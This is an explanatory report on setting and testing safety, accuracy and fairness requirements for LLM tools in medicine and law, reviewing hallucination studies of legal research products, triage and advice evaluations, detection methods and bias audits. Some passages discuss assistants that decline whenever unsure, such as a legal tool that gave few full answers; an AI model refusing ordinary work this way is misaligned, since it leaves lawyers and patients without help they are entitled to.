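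*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) demonstrates a method for deciding when an LLM product is ready, using this system as the example. Aparna Komarla founded Redo.io, so this is not an outside evaluation. After each round of testing, the team fills in a card with the model, prompt, scoring rubric, results and decision, and the reasons for each choice. The team may release the system only if it reaches a minimum score on every dimension of the rubric and a minimum average.

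The rubric had nine dimensions, such as whether a report mentions sample sizes and whether it attributes disparities to systemic factors rather than to a group's supposed criminality. In the second round, an LLM judge scored 30 reports 15 times each, and three experts scored them once. The judge's scores averaged 0.92 out of 1, and the experts' averaged 0.88.

Those averages include two low scores from the judge, 0.74 for comparing the statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limitations of the data. A report that is weak on either could mislead a court even if the rest is excellent. The system would have failed if the minimum had been 0.80 on every dimension, and the team decided to keep working on it.

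However, Komarla and Szymanski had set no minimum scores in advance, although their own method calls for them. They report this and mention 0.80 only as an illustration. Their decision to hold the system back looks sensible, but they made that judgement after seeing the scores, which the method should prevent.

The experts' scores were also hard to use. The three experts agreed barely more than they would by chance, with an agreement score of 0.08 out of 1. Komarla and Szymanski blame an ambiguous rubric, but agreement may also be low because most of the experts' scores were high and varied little. The experts gave an average of 0.96 on limitations, so they and the judge disagreed about whether that problem existed.

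A written record can contain mistakes, but readers can at least spot inconsistencies in it. For example, Komarla and Szymanski write that one judge scored all 11 candidate configurations, but their table of results lists a different judge for three of them.

### When requirements conflict

A legal research assistant that declines to answer whenever it is unsure will cite few invented cases, but it will also leave lawyers without help on the hardest questions. A hospital needs a log of what its AI assistant read and wrote to investigate a missing allergy, but the log is another copy of the patient's record that someone could leak. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulty of specifying trade-offs, such as those between privacy, security and explainability, among the known problems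 with requirements for AI.

Better design can reduce some conflicts before anyone has to rank values. The hospital's log could record which versions of the record and the model were used instead of storing a full copy of the text, if the hospital can reconstruct the input later. The hospital could also limit access to a few investigators and delete entries once the period for complaints has passed. When its answer is uncertain, the legal assistant could show the relevant passages and leave the conclusion to the lawyer. There are three main ways to resolve the conflicts that remain.

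The first is a fixed order of priority. Spiekermann and Winkler draw on the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values have a natural hierarchy. Respect ranks above efficiency, for example, because respect is good in itself, while efficiency is good only as a means to something else. A fixed order is predictable and hard to change under commercial pressure. If applied strictly, however, it lets a tiny gain in the higher value justify any loss in the lower one. For example, an assistant that put avoiding errors above everything else would never answer. Efficiency can also serve a higher value, as when faster work gets a letter to the family doctor before the patient runs out of tablets.

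A team can instead set a threshold for each requirement. The law firm might accept at most 1% wrong citations and require a useful answer to at least 80% of its test questions. Unlike a weighted average, thresholds prevent a strong result in one area from making up for a dangerous result in another. But if no available product meets every threshold, the team must relax one or go without a product, and the thresholds don't show which choice is right.

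Documented case-by-case judgement is the most flexible approach. The people responsible weigh each conflict and record their decision, their reasons and any dissent. This suits situations that nobody foresaw, such as a patient who wants a diagnosis left out of her letter, but it is slow, and two hospitals may treat similar patients differently. The record helps only if it is read by someone who can reverse the decision.

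These approaches work best together. The law sets the outer limits, as Spiekermann and Winkler also propose, and minimum thresholds protect people from serious harm. Within those limits, documented judgement can settle the rest. Fixed priorities, such as a presumption that patient safety outweighs saving a doctor's time, are most useful as a starting point for that judgement.

### Do numbers replace moral judgement?

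Critics can argue that this approach replaces moral judgement with whatever is easy to count. A pharmacist can count missing allergies much more easily than letters that describe a frightened patient as "difficult". A team with a target only for missing allergies will spend its time on those. A single rate also hides which patients bear the risk. One omission in 1,000 can sound acceptable even when most of the omissions affect patients whose records came from abroad.

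Spiekermann and Winkler accept part of this objection. They doubt that anyone can prove with numbers that a product is ethical, because people perceive values differently, and they recommend collecting users' stories and experiences as well. They also suggest measuring a team's "ethical maturity" by how many of the value clusters it addresses in the design. This count measures the team's effort, and a conscientious team can still build an assistant that leaves out allergies.

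A hospital that uses an LLM assistant accepts some rate of omissions, whether or not it writes the rate down. Stating an explicit limit lets patients and regulators object to it. Komarla and Szymanski describe setting a threshold as the point where a commitment to quality "becomes a number somebody has to defend". On this view, choosing the number is a moral judgement, and the test only checks whether the system meets it.

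This reply works well for harms that people can define and detect, such as a missing allergy or an invented precedent. It is less convincing for respect or dignity, where a score may seem more precise than it is, as the disagreement among the three experts suggests. A hospital could still test for those values by writing the requirement in words, asking patients to read a sample of letters and judge whether they meet it, and requiring a named person to respond to the patients' findings.

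### How often do practitioners write ethical requirements down?

Principles probably don't often become testable requirements, but the evidence is thin. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 159 studies and concluded that in practice, teams either omit responsible-AI requirements or state them mostly as high-level project objectives. The interviews with Finnish executives and consultants described earlier are consistent with that conclusion. Lu, Zhu and colleagues advise teams to make these requirements measurable where sensible and to avoid vague ones that nobody can verify.

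Ahmad and colleagues surveyed 29 people who had worked on AI systems. Most agreed that requirements should address human needs, such as explanations and user control. Three did not write requirements for their AI software. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and 16 described themselves as researchers. People who agree to answer a survey about requirements probably care about them more than most, so the true share of teams that don't write them may well be higher.

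Both publications predate most of the LLM products now in hospitals and law firms, and surveys record what people say about their projects. A more reliable estimate would come from reading the specifications of deployed systems and counting how many ethical requirements have a threshold and an owner, but companies have little reason to publish those documents.

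## How accurate and safe must a model be for medical or legal use?

A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a model is safe enough, because safety involves several abilities and a model can have some without the others. For example, a chatbot may describe a patient's illness correctly but fail to send her to hospital. Deployers therefore do better to set a separate requirement for each ability. The examples in the table are invented.

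| Part of safety | Discharge assistant | Legal research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Every dose in the draft matches the medication chart | Every statement of law is correct on the day of the answer |
| Completeness | The draft lists tests that still await a result | The answer includes binding cases that hurt the client |
| Recognising emergencies | A dangerous late test result appears at the top of the draft | The answer warns that the time to appeal runs out tomorrow |
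| Declining or referring when unsure | Where two records conflict, the draft has a marked gap for the doctor to fill | If the search finds no authority, the answer states this |
| Resistance to misleading input | An outdated note does not override the current chart | The answer corrects a false premise in the question |
| Stability after updates | The new version passes the tests that the old one passed | Questions that got correct answers last month still do |

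The parts need separate thresholds because improving one can make another worse, as when an assistant makes fewer false statements by declining more questions.

### Progress since 2023

*Walking a Tightrope* (Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues, 2023), an early study covering both medicine and law, tested GPT-3.5 and two much smaller open models on six sets of questions and summarising tasks. Few of the factuality scores exceeded 90%, and the team concluded that LLMs were not yet suitable for high-risk domains.

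The automatic scoring was also flawed. The answer "Yes, No, Maybe" got a high mark because it contained the right word. Safety scores were nearly perfect, but the software checked for problems such as offensive language, so a polite answer recommending a fatal dose might well have passed.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the change is hard to measure because researchers rarely give old and new models the same test. The Chinese fertility test described earlier is a partial exception. In that test, the best model gave unsafe or misleading advice about a quarter as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo.

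### Errors and omissions in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with tests from 2026) provides some of the most detailed recent evidence. The team rewrote 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, so that nobody could identify the patients. Physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. A model makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out a needed one. The team counted an error as severe only if all three physicians who rated that action agreed.

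The main comparison covered 20 LLMs and four clinical products that search medical references before answering. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical products did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a hospital that tests only whether a model's statements are true will miss most of these errors.

These percentages describe what could happen if someone followed the advice and did nothing else, which no patient did. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The rates are therefore probably too high for a doctor who wants a second opinion, but more realistic for someone who treats the answer as a complete plan.

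Wu and colleagues also made 1,000 variants of the cases by changing details that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated item in the medical history. Every model scored lower on the variants, though the drop was smaller for the clinical products than for the general models. Real records are full of irrelevant detail, so a hospital should test models on unedited records.

### Recognising an emergency

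OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the tool's first independent safety test. Researchers wrote 60 cases, from minor complaints to emergencies, and tested the tool on 16 versions of each. They varied the patient's race and gender, barriers such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

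ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the test's emergencies, according to the abstract in UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. Its alerts for a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

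The tool also sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor (Digital Health Insights, 2026). A limit on missed emergencies therefore needs to be paired with a limit on needless referrals, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by sending everyone to hospital.

The 52% comes from 64 answers about only four cases, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Two cases describe severe asthma and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The tool under-triaged one of the four cases in their standard versions.

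Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the standard versions of all 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompts, the models' advice was within the accepted range 82% of the time. Their results on the four emergencies depended heavily on the format:

| Question | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
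| Original prompt | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | The model's own words | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

All the failures in the middle row were advice to seek care the same day, which the graders classified as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Whether that error is dangerous depends on how soon the patient goes. Someone who leaves for a clinic at once will probably be all right, but someone with failing lungs who waits until the evening may not be.

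Format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma case in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. It makes sense to test a triage tool in the format that patients will see, and to have clinicians judge the actual wording.

Misleading input is a separate weakness. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that when friends or relatives played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. An odds ratio of that size would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. Families often do say that it is probably nothing, so tests should include this kind of input.

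### Why a good model can fail with a patient

In all these tests, the model received a written case containing the information it needed, which patients don't supply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Each participant read a scenario, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

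When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%, respectively. These people did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

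In the transcripts of conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, well below 94.9%, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only partial information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

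The second loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. In the users' final lists, 39% were relevant, which is hardly better, so people mostly could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. A doctor handles both problems by asking questions and then committing to a recommendation.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models may well ask better questions than the three they tested. The participants were also paid £2.25 to pretend to be patients, and someone who is really in pain might describe it more fully or might panic. The numbers should not be applied to current chatbots, but the study still supports testing models with people. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did with a model. LLMs playing patients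 were not an adequate substitute for the participants either, because they named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did.

Doctors also lose information from a chatbot, though less of it. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 US physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4. The plans were better with AI help but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used the chatbot averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

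The acceptance criterion for a public health chatbot should therefore measure what users decide to do after the conversation. The discharge assistant takes its input from the record, so the quality of its draft and what the doctor changes before signing matter more.

### Error rates in legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial products between March and May 2024. All three search a database before answering, as the legal research assistant does. Some vendors had advertised this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, as a cure for hallucination. The researchers asked each tool more than 200 questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The last column is a rough calculation from their results.

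| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete or declined | Hallucinated, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | About one in five |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 33% | 25% | Nearly half |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 17% | 62% | Nearly half |

Ask Practical Law AI gave few full answers, and those were about as unreliable as Westlaw's, even though it looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the second column of figures. Declining to answer makes a tool safer only if it declines the questions it would have got wrong. A limit on errors should therefore be set as a share of the answers given, not of all the questions asked.

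Many of the errors were subtler than an invented case. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of its holding. It also produced the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. The tool's answers were the longest, which gave it more chances to get something wrong. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

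The questions included overruled precedents and disagreements between courts, so they were harder than much everyday legal research. But hallucination rates were only slightly lower on general questions like those in the bar exam. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, which is an encouraging sign that they can resist misleading input.

These results no longer describe current products accurately. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls it foolish to cite them against vendors now, because legal tools and general models have both improved greatly. It also finds that most vendors no longer promise zero hallucinations. LexisNexis, for example, changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" citations in the title of a blog post. By then, at least one lawyer had relied on the original wording, and a court fined him $3,500.

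On 200 questions about US law, a newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), compared three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers who did the research themselves. An answer counted as accurate only if nothing in it was incorrect. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products scored within four points of each other and matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy. In a press release, Alexi reported 80% accuracy for its own product and 71% for the lawyers.

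That is a large improvement for general chatbots. Earlier research cited by Magesh and colleagues found that they hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. The tests used different questions, but this probably doesn't explain the whole change. Still, at 80% accuracy, one answer in five contains some error. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the products did worse on questions that span several jurisdictions. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the test leaves out the market leaders, so it doesn't measure how much the products that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

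### Changes after testing

There is little direct evidence on how safety changes when a provider updates a product. An earlier LLRX post quotes Magesh and colleagues as noticing that the tools' responses, particularly Lexis+ AI's, changed during their study. Wu and colleagues tested some products both by hand and through the automated connection that software developers use. In every case where they had both results, the product did worse when tested by hand, although the test dates also differed. A hospital should therefore test the version that its staff will use.

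Changing the wording of a prompt can also affect safety. In *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, Esmaeilzadeh (2025) tested six prompt styles on three models. Critical safety problems appeared in 8.9% of responses when the prompt asked the model to consider risks first, compared with 16.2% for a plain request. But each style produced only 15 responses, and neither percentage matches a whole number of responses out of 15, so the size of the effect is doubtful.

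A provider should have to notify deployers before it updates a model, because they can't repeat their acceptance tests after an update they don't know about. Even an update that raises the average score can introduce errors in cases the old version handled well, so the deployer should compare the two versions question by question.

### Two ways to detect hallucinations

Developers can also try to catch individual errors during use. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for LLMs, discusses two methods for doing this.

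The first needs no reference documents. Software asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If the model is guessing, its answers will tend to differ. Suppose that ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The spread can be expressed as entropy, which is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

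Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat 0.80 as evidence of hallucination, but a deployer would first have to choose a cut-off by testing the method on questions with known answers. Chaturvedi and colleagues also give a normalised value of 0.73, which is the entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of groups. This measure can mislead because an even split between two answers and ten different answers both get a value of 1.

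This method misses consistent errors. If most of the training text was written before a precedent was overruled, the model may cite that precedent ten times out of ten, and the entropy will be 0. The method can also raise false alarms. If three antibiotics suit a patient equally well, a model may name each of them some of the time without making a mistake.

The second method uses software to split the answer into claims and check whether a trusted document supports each one. If the documents support three claims out of four, the answer scores 0.75. With a threshold of 0.85, the software sends the answer to a person for review.

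Longer answers can pass with more unsupported claims. If the share of supported claims must be at least 0.85, an answer with four claims passes only if all four are supported, but a discharge letter with 20 claims can pass with three unsupported ones. One of those three could give a dose ten times too high. It would be safer to require support for every claim about a drug or dose, and to use an average only for the rest.

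The sources may also be wrong or out of date, and the checking software can misread them. Lexis+ AI once presented a Missouri law against unauthorised camping as valid, citing a case that describes the law but in which the court struck it down. A checker that looks for similar wording would find the description in the judgment and approve the claim.

Neither method detects omissions, which made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. The record can fully support every statement in a letter that leaves out a penicillin allergy, and ten drafts can all omit the allergy. To catch omissions, the software has to start from the record and check that each important item appears in the draft. This is feasible for a list of allergies but much harder for a legal argument that nobody thought of.

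### What the proofs about hallucination show

People often take two mathematical results to mean that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala proved one in 2023, as Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) note in an earlier version of their paper. It applies to calibrated models, roughly those that assign probabilities to statements that match how common such statements are in their training text. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues' summary, these models have a minimum hallucination rate set by the share of facts that appear only once in that text.

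The number of facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how many similar facts are missing from it. A calibrated model gives some probability to plausible statements about those missing facts, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false. If 5% of the filing dates of obscure lawsuits appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated model that produces such dates from memory would have to make up roughly 5% or more of them.

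This result does not apply to every product built on a model. Developers can train a model to decline to answer when its confidence is low, which breaks the calibration that the proof assumes. They can also have software look up the filing date, so the date does not have to be stored in the model. The proof also does not cover mistakes in reading a retrieved document, which caused many of the legal errors above.

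The other result uses the theory of computation to show that any LLM must hallucinate on some inputs. It does not show how common those inputs are or whether users would enter them. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates, so the theorem must either exclude such programs or count their refusals as failures.

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that organisations should govern hallucination rather than wait for it to disappear. This is sensible advice, and the proofs count against any promise of a general model that answers everything and is never wrong. But the proofs don't set a minimum error rate for a particular product doing a particular job. A hospital has to measure whether its discharge assistant gets one dose wrong in 100 or one in 100,000.

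### Perfect, professional, or better than nothing?

The hospital also has to decide what to compare the measured rate with. No current LLM is perfect at open-ended medical or legal advice, and neither is any doctor or lawyer. Requiring perfection for all uses would deny help to people who have no professional to ask. Perfection works better as a standard for narrow tasks that ordinary software can check. For example, there is little excuse for a legal research tool that cites a nonexistent case, because a program can look up every citation in a database before the lawyer sees the answer.

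A competent professional is a more natural standard when a tool would do a professional's work, but the evidence varies by task. The tools in the Vals test did at least as well as the lawyers. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, many AI systems outscored physicians, including those who had AI help. The scoring may have favoured the AI systems somewhat, because LLMs generated the list of possible actions that physicians then reviewed, and a good idea that no model had suggested would receive no points.

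In simulated psychiatric consultations, however, *MentalHospital* (2026) found that clinicians outperformed the strongest specialised medical model on objective measures of clinical competence, trainees by an average of 27 percentage points and experts by 37. The study compared 12 LLMs with 14 trainees and eight experts. The best LLMs scored higher than the experts on expressed empathy and appropriateness of treatment, but lower on interviewing. The interviewing result fits Bean and colleagues' finding that chatbots failed to draw out the relevant facts from the public. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that clinicians still do better in real triage, where information is incomplete, and that patients should not use public LLMs for it.

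A model needs to meet the professional standard on each part of safety separately, and above all on severe errors, because one that matches doctors on average may still miss more heart attacks.

The third standard is the help that a person would otherwise get. Wu and colleagues argue that it matters because specialists are scarce and delay does harm. They calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. But doing nothing is an easy standard to beat, and these patients already had a doctor who was asking a specialist for advice. The realistic alternative was that doctor's own plan, followed later by the specialist's reply.

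This standard can also be hard to meet. The chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues failed it, because people who used a search engine or their own knowledge did at least as well as people who used the chatbots. A chatbot may still meet the standard on easier tasks. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists explaining medical jargon and preparing questions for an appointment among the ways chatbots can help.

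The choice between the last two standards greatly affects access to help. A tenant who faces eviction and cannot afford a lawyer may get much better help from a tool that gives a fully correct answer 80% of the time than from a web search. The professional standard could keep that tool from her if housing lawyers do better. However, she cannot tell which answers are not fully correct, and she may lose her flat if she relies on one of them.

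Comparing a tool with what people have now can also make a poor service permanent. If a city closes its legal advice centre because a chatbot is available, the chatbot would be compared with no service at all, and almost any chatbot would pass. Regulators could guard against this by comparing the tool with the service people had before it was introduced.

The most defensible rule is probably to match the standard to what the tool replaces. A tool that takes over a professional's task should be at least as safe as a competent professional doing it. A tool for people who would otherwise have no professional help should leave them clearly better off in a trial with real users, and it should refer them to a person when the stakes are high. That referral is useful only if a clinic or advice centre will see them.

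## How is fairness defined and measured?

Researchers define fairness in several ways, and a system can meet one definition while failing another. A hospital that requires fair triage therefore has to choose which definition to test. The table gives four common definitions for two groups, A and B, such as women and men. P(x given y) means the share of cases with x among those with y.

| Definition | Question | Formula |
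|---|---|---|
| Similar treatment of similar cases | Would this patient get the same advice if only her group were different? | P(advice given the facts and A) = P(advice given the facts and B) |
| Equal error rates | Does the system miss, and wrongly flag, the same share of each group? | P(flagged given urgent and A) = P(flagged given urgent and B), and likewise for patients who are not urgent |
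| Equal calibration | Does a rating mean the same thing in each group? | P(urgent given the rating and A) = P(urgent given the rating and B) |
| Equal quality of service | Are answers as good in one language or dialect as in another? | Average score in A = average score in B |

Similar treatment is harder to define for free text than for a yes-or-no decision. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) allows the wording of two answers to differ but requires them to have similar conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. A chatbot that gave two patients the same advice but lectured only one of them about taking her tablets would not meet this requirement.

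A hospital could compare the share of each group that gets urgent care, a measure called demographic parity. It is easy to calculate but ignores need. If the women who come to the hospital are sicker than the men, equal shares would leave some women waiting too long.

### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

Suppose a triage tool finds 80% of the urgent patients in each group, and 80% of the patients it flags in each group are urgent. Group A has more urgent patients.

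| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Urgent | 400 | 200 |
| Urgent and flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Not urgent but flagged | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms, as a share of non-urgent patients | 80/600 = 13.3% | 40/800 = 5% |

In both groups, 80% of the tool's flags are correct, but a non-urgent patient in group A is nearly three times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. If the hospital raised group B's false-alarm rate to 13.3% to match group A's, the tool would wrongly flag about 107 patients in group B, and only 60% of its flags there would be correct.

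The conflict follows from how the rates are related. If p is the share of patients who are urgent,

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − share of flags that are correct)/(share of flags that are correct) × share of urgent patients found

If p differs between groups but the last two quantities are equal, the false-alarm rates must differ. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of LLMs in emergency triage, cites Chouldechova's proof that these criteria are incompatible except in degenerate cases, such as a tool that makes no mistakes. The conflict shrinks as a tool improves. If both 80% figures rose to 99%, the false-alarm rates would be about 0.7% and 0.25%.

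The result applies to an LLM that sorts people into classes or scores their risk, if the outcome can later be observed and its frequency differs between groups. Ranking emergency patients and predicting whether defendants will reoffend are examples. The result doesn't apply to the discharge assistant, which makes no prediction. It also doesn't justify a model treating two versions of the same patient differently, because both have the same medical need.

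### The paired test

In a paired test, researchers write each case twice, change only the patient's or party's group, and compare the answers. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 pairs through a triage chatbot. The chatbot advises urgent care only for version A in 110 pairs and only for version B in 40. In the other 850, both versions get the same advice.

The gap is (110 − 40)/1,000, or 7 percentage points. The 850 matching pairs add equally to both totals and cancel out, so the evidence of a lean towards one group comes from the 150 pairs that differ. If the group made no difference, each of those would be as likely to go one way as the other, and about 75 would favour each version. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

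(110 − 40)² / (110 + 40) ≈ 32.7

Chance would produce a value this large less than once in ten million tests. If all 1,000 pairs had differed, 535 one way and 465 the other, the gap would still be 7 points, but the test value would be only 4.9. Chance would produce a value that large about 3% of the time.

LLM answers also vary between runs, so the hospital should measure this variation by repeating some cases unchanged. If 8% of repeats differ, this noise could account for about 80 of the 150 differing pairs. Noise should favour each version equally, in about 40 pairs each, which leaves 70 pairs that all favour version A.

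The test doesn't show which version got the right advice. Version B's advice may leave a patient without needed care, or version A's may send a patient for unnecessary care. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) therefore counts advice that is not urgent enough separately from advice that is too urgent.

If an audit uses only one name per group, the effect of a name can look like racial bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) found that one small model seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, and it nearly vanished with the other, Todd Walsh.

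*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) points out that changing only a person's group label, such as race, leaves everything that depends on the label unchanged. If police arrest one group more readily, a paired test that changes a defendant's race but keeps his arrest record will miss the unfairness in the record.

### When equal output would be the error

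A model that gave the same advice to a 25-year-old woman and a man with sudden pain low in the abdomen would be wrong about one of them. A doctor needs to know whether the woman is pregnant, because a pregnancy outside the womb can kill her, but asking the man would be absurd.

Researchers usually leave such cases out. In the triage audit, Young and Matthews excluded obstetric patients from the start and left 22 other sex-linked cases unpaired. The law has similar exceptions. A defendant's occupation should not normally affect his sentence, but it may be relevant if he is an official who took bribes.

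Leaving out cases where two patients should get different answers makes the test cleaner, but it doesn't check whether the model distinguishes between them correctly. Before testing, a hospital could ask clinicians to sort the cases into those where the answers should match and those where they should differ. For the second set, the clinicians would write down how the answers should differ, and a model would fail if it treated the two patients alike.

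Race is harder to classify than sex. It can be a rough guide to inherited risk, but a family history is usually a better one, so I would put most race pairs in the first set.

### What the medical studies found

The largest study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

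*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for some groups, including patients described as Black or homeless. So the bias often meant more care, which can harm patients who don't need it.

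In the 2026 triage audit, Young and Matthews used a Boston hospital's records to make 9,346 pairs, changing the patient's sex and first name between the two versions in each pair. They asked five models to give each version an urgency level from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the two versions got different levels. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did.

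| Model | Pairs that differ | Ratio | Pairs that differ with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender, because every figure in the first column exceeds a 5% limit they set in advance. The last column casts doubt on this for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, which changed their answers about as often, or more often, when the name, age, sex and gendered pronouns were removed. Without those details, the two versions of a case should be identical, so the remaining differences are probably noise.

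The direction of DeepSeek's changes is much better evidence of bias. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.15 when the prompts stated the patient's sex and 1.00 when they didn't. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

Group measures would have missed this. The shares of women and men whom DeepSeek put in the two most urgent levels differed by only 2.4 percentage points. DeepSeek was also well calibrated, since at each urgency level the shares of women and men whom the hospital had admitted differed by at most 1.3 points.

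By contrast, the November 2026 pain study by Young and Matthews found no significant difference in any of its 1,386 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician, varying the patient's race and sex. On the clinician's cases, they could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. A looser correction, applied within each configuration, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients.

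The results for opioids are less precise and, for some models, don't rule out a difference of up to 16 percentage points in how often they offered the drug. The choice of model mattered far more. One model gave the White male reference patient the high dose in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%.

Earlier research using the same clinician's cases found significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, so newer models are probably fairer on this task. This doesn't contradict the triage results, because those concern a different decision and mostly different models. Neither study included the strongest models from the leading American companies.

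### Tests of sentencing and legal advice

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took real Chinese criminal cases and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court. This gave them 177,100 versions covering 65 characteristics that should not affect the sentence. They tested 15 models with randomness set to its minimum, and changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average.

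To separate bias from noise, one study of 15 models counted how many details shifted the sentences each model gave defendants consistently in one direction. Testing 96 details at the 10% significance level should produce about ten significant results per model by chance, and 14 of the 15 models had more than chance would plausibly explain. Where sex mattered, the models generally treated women more leniently. They tended to treat defendants with rural household registration more harshly. Both patterns match research on human judges.

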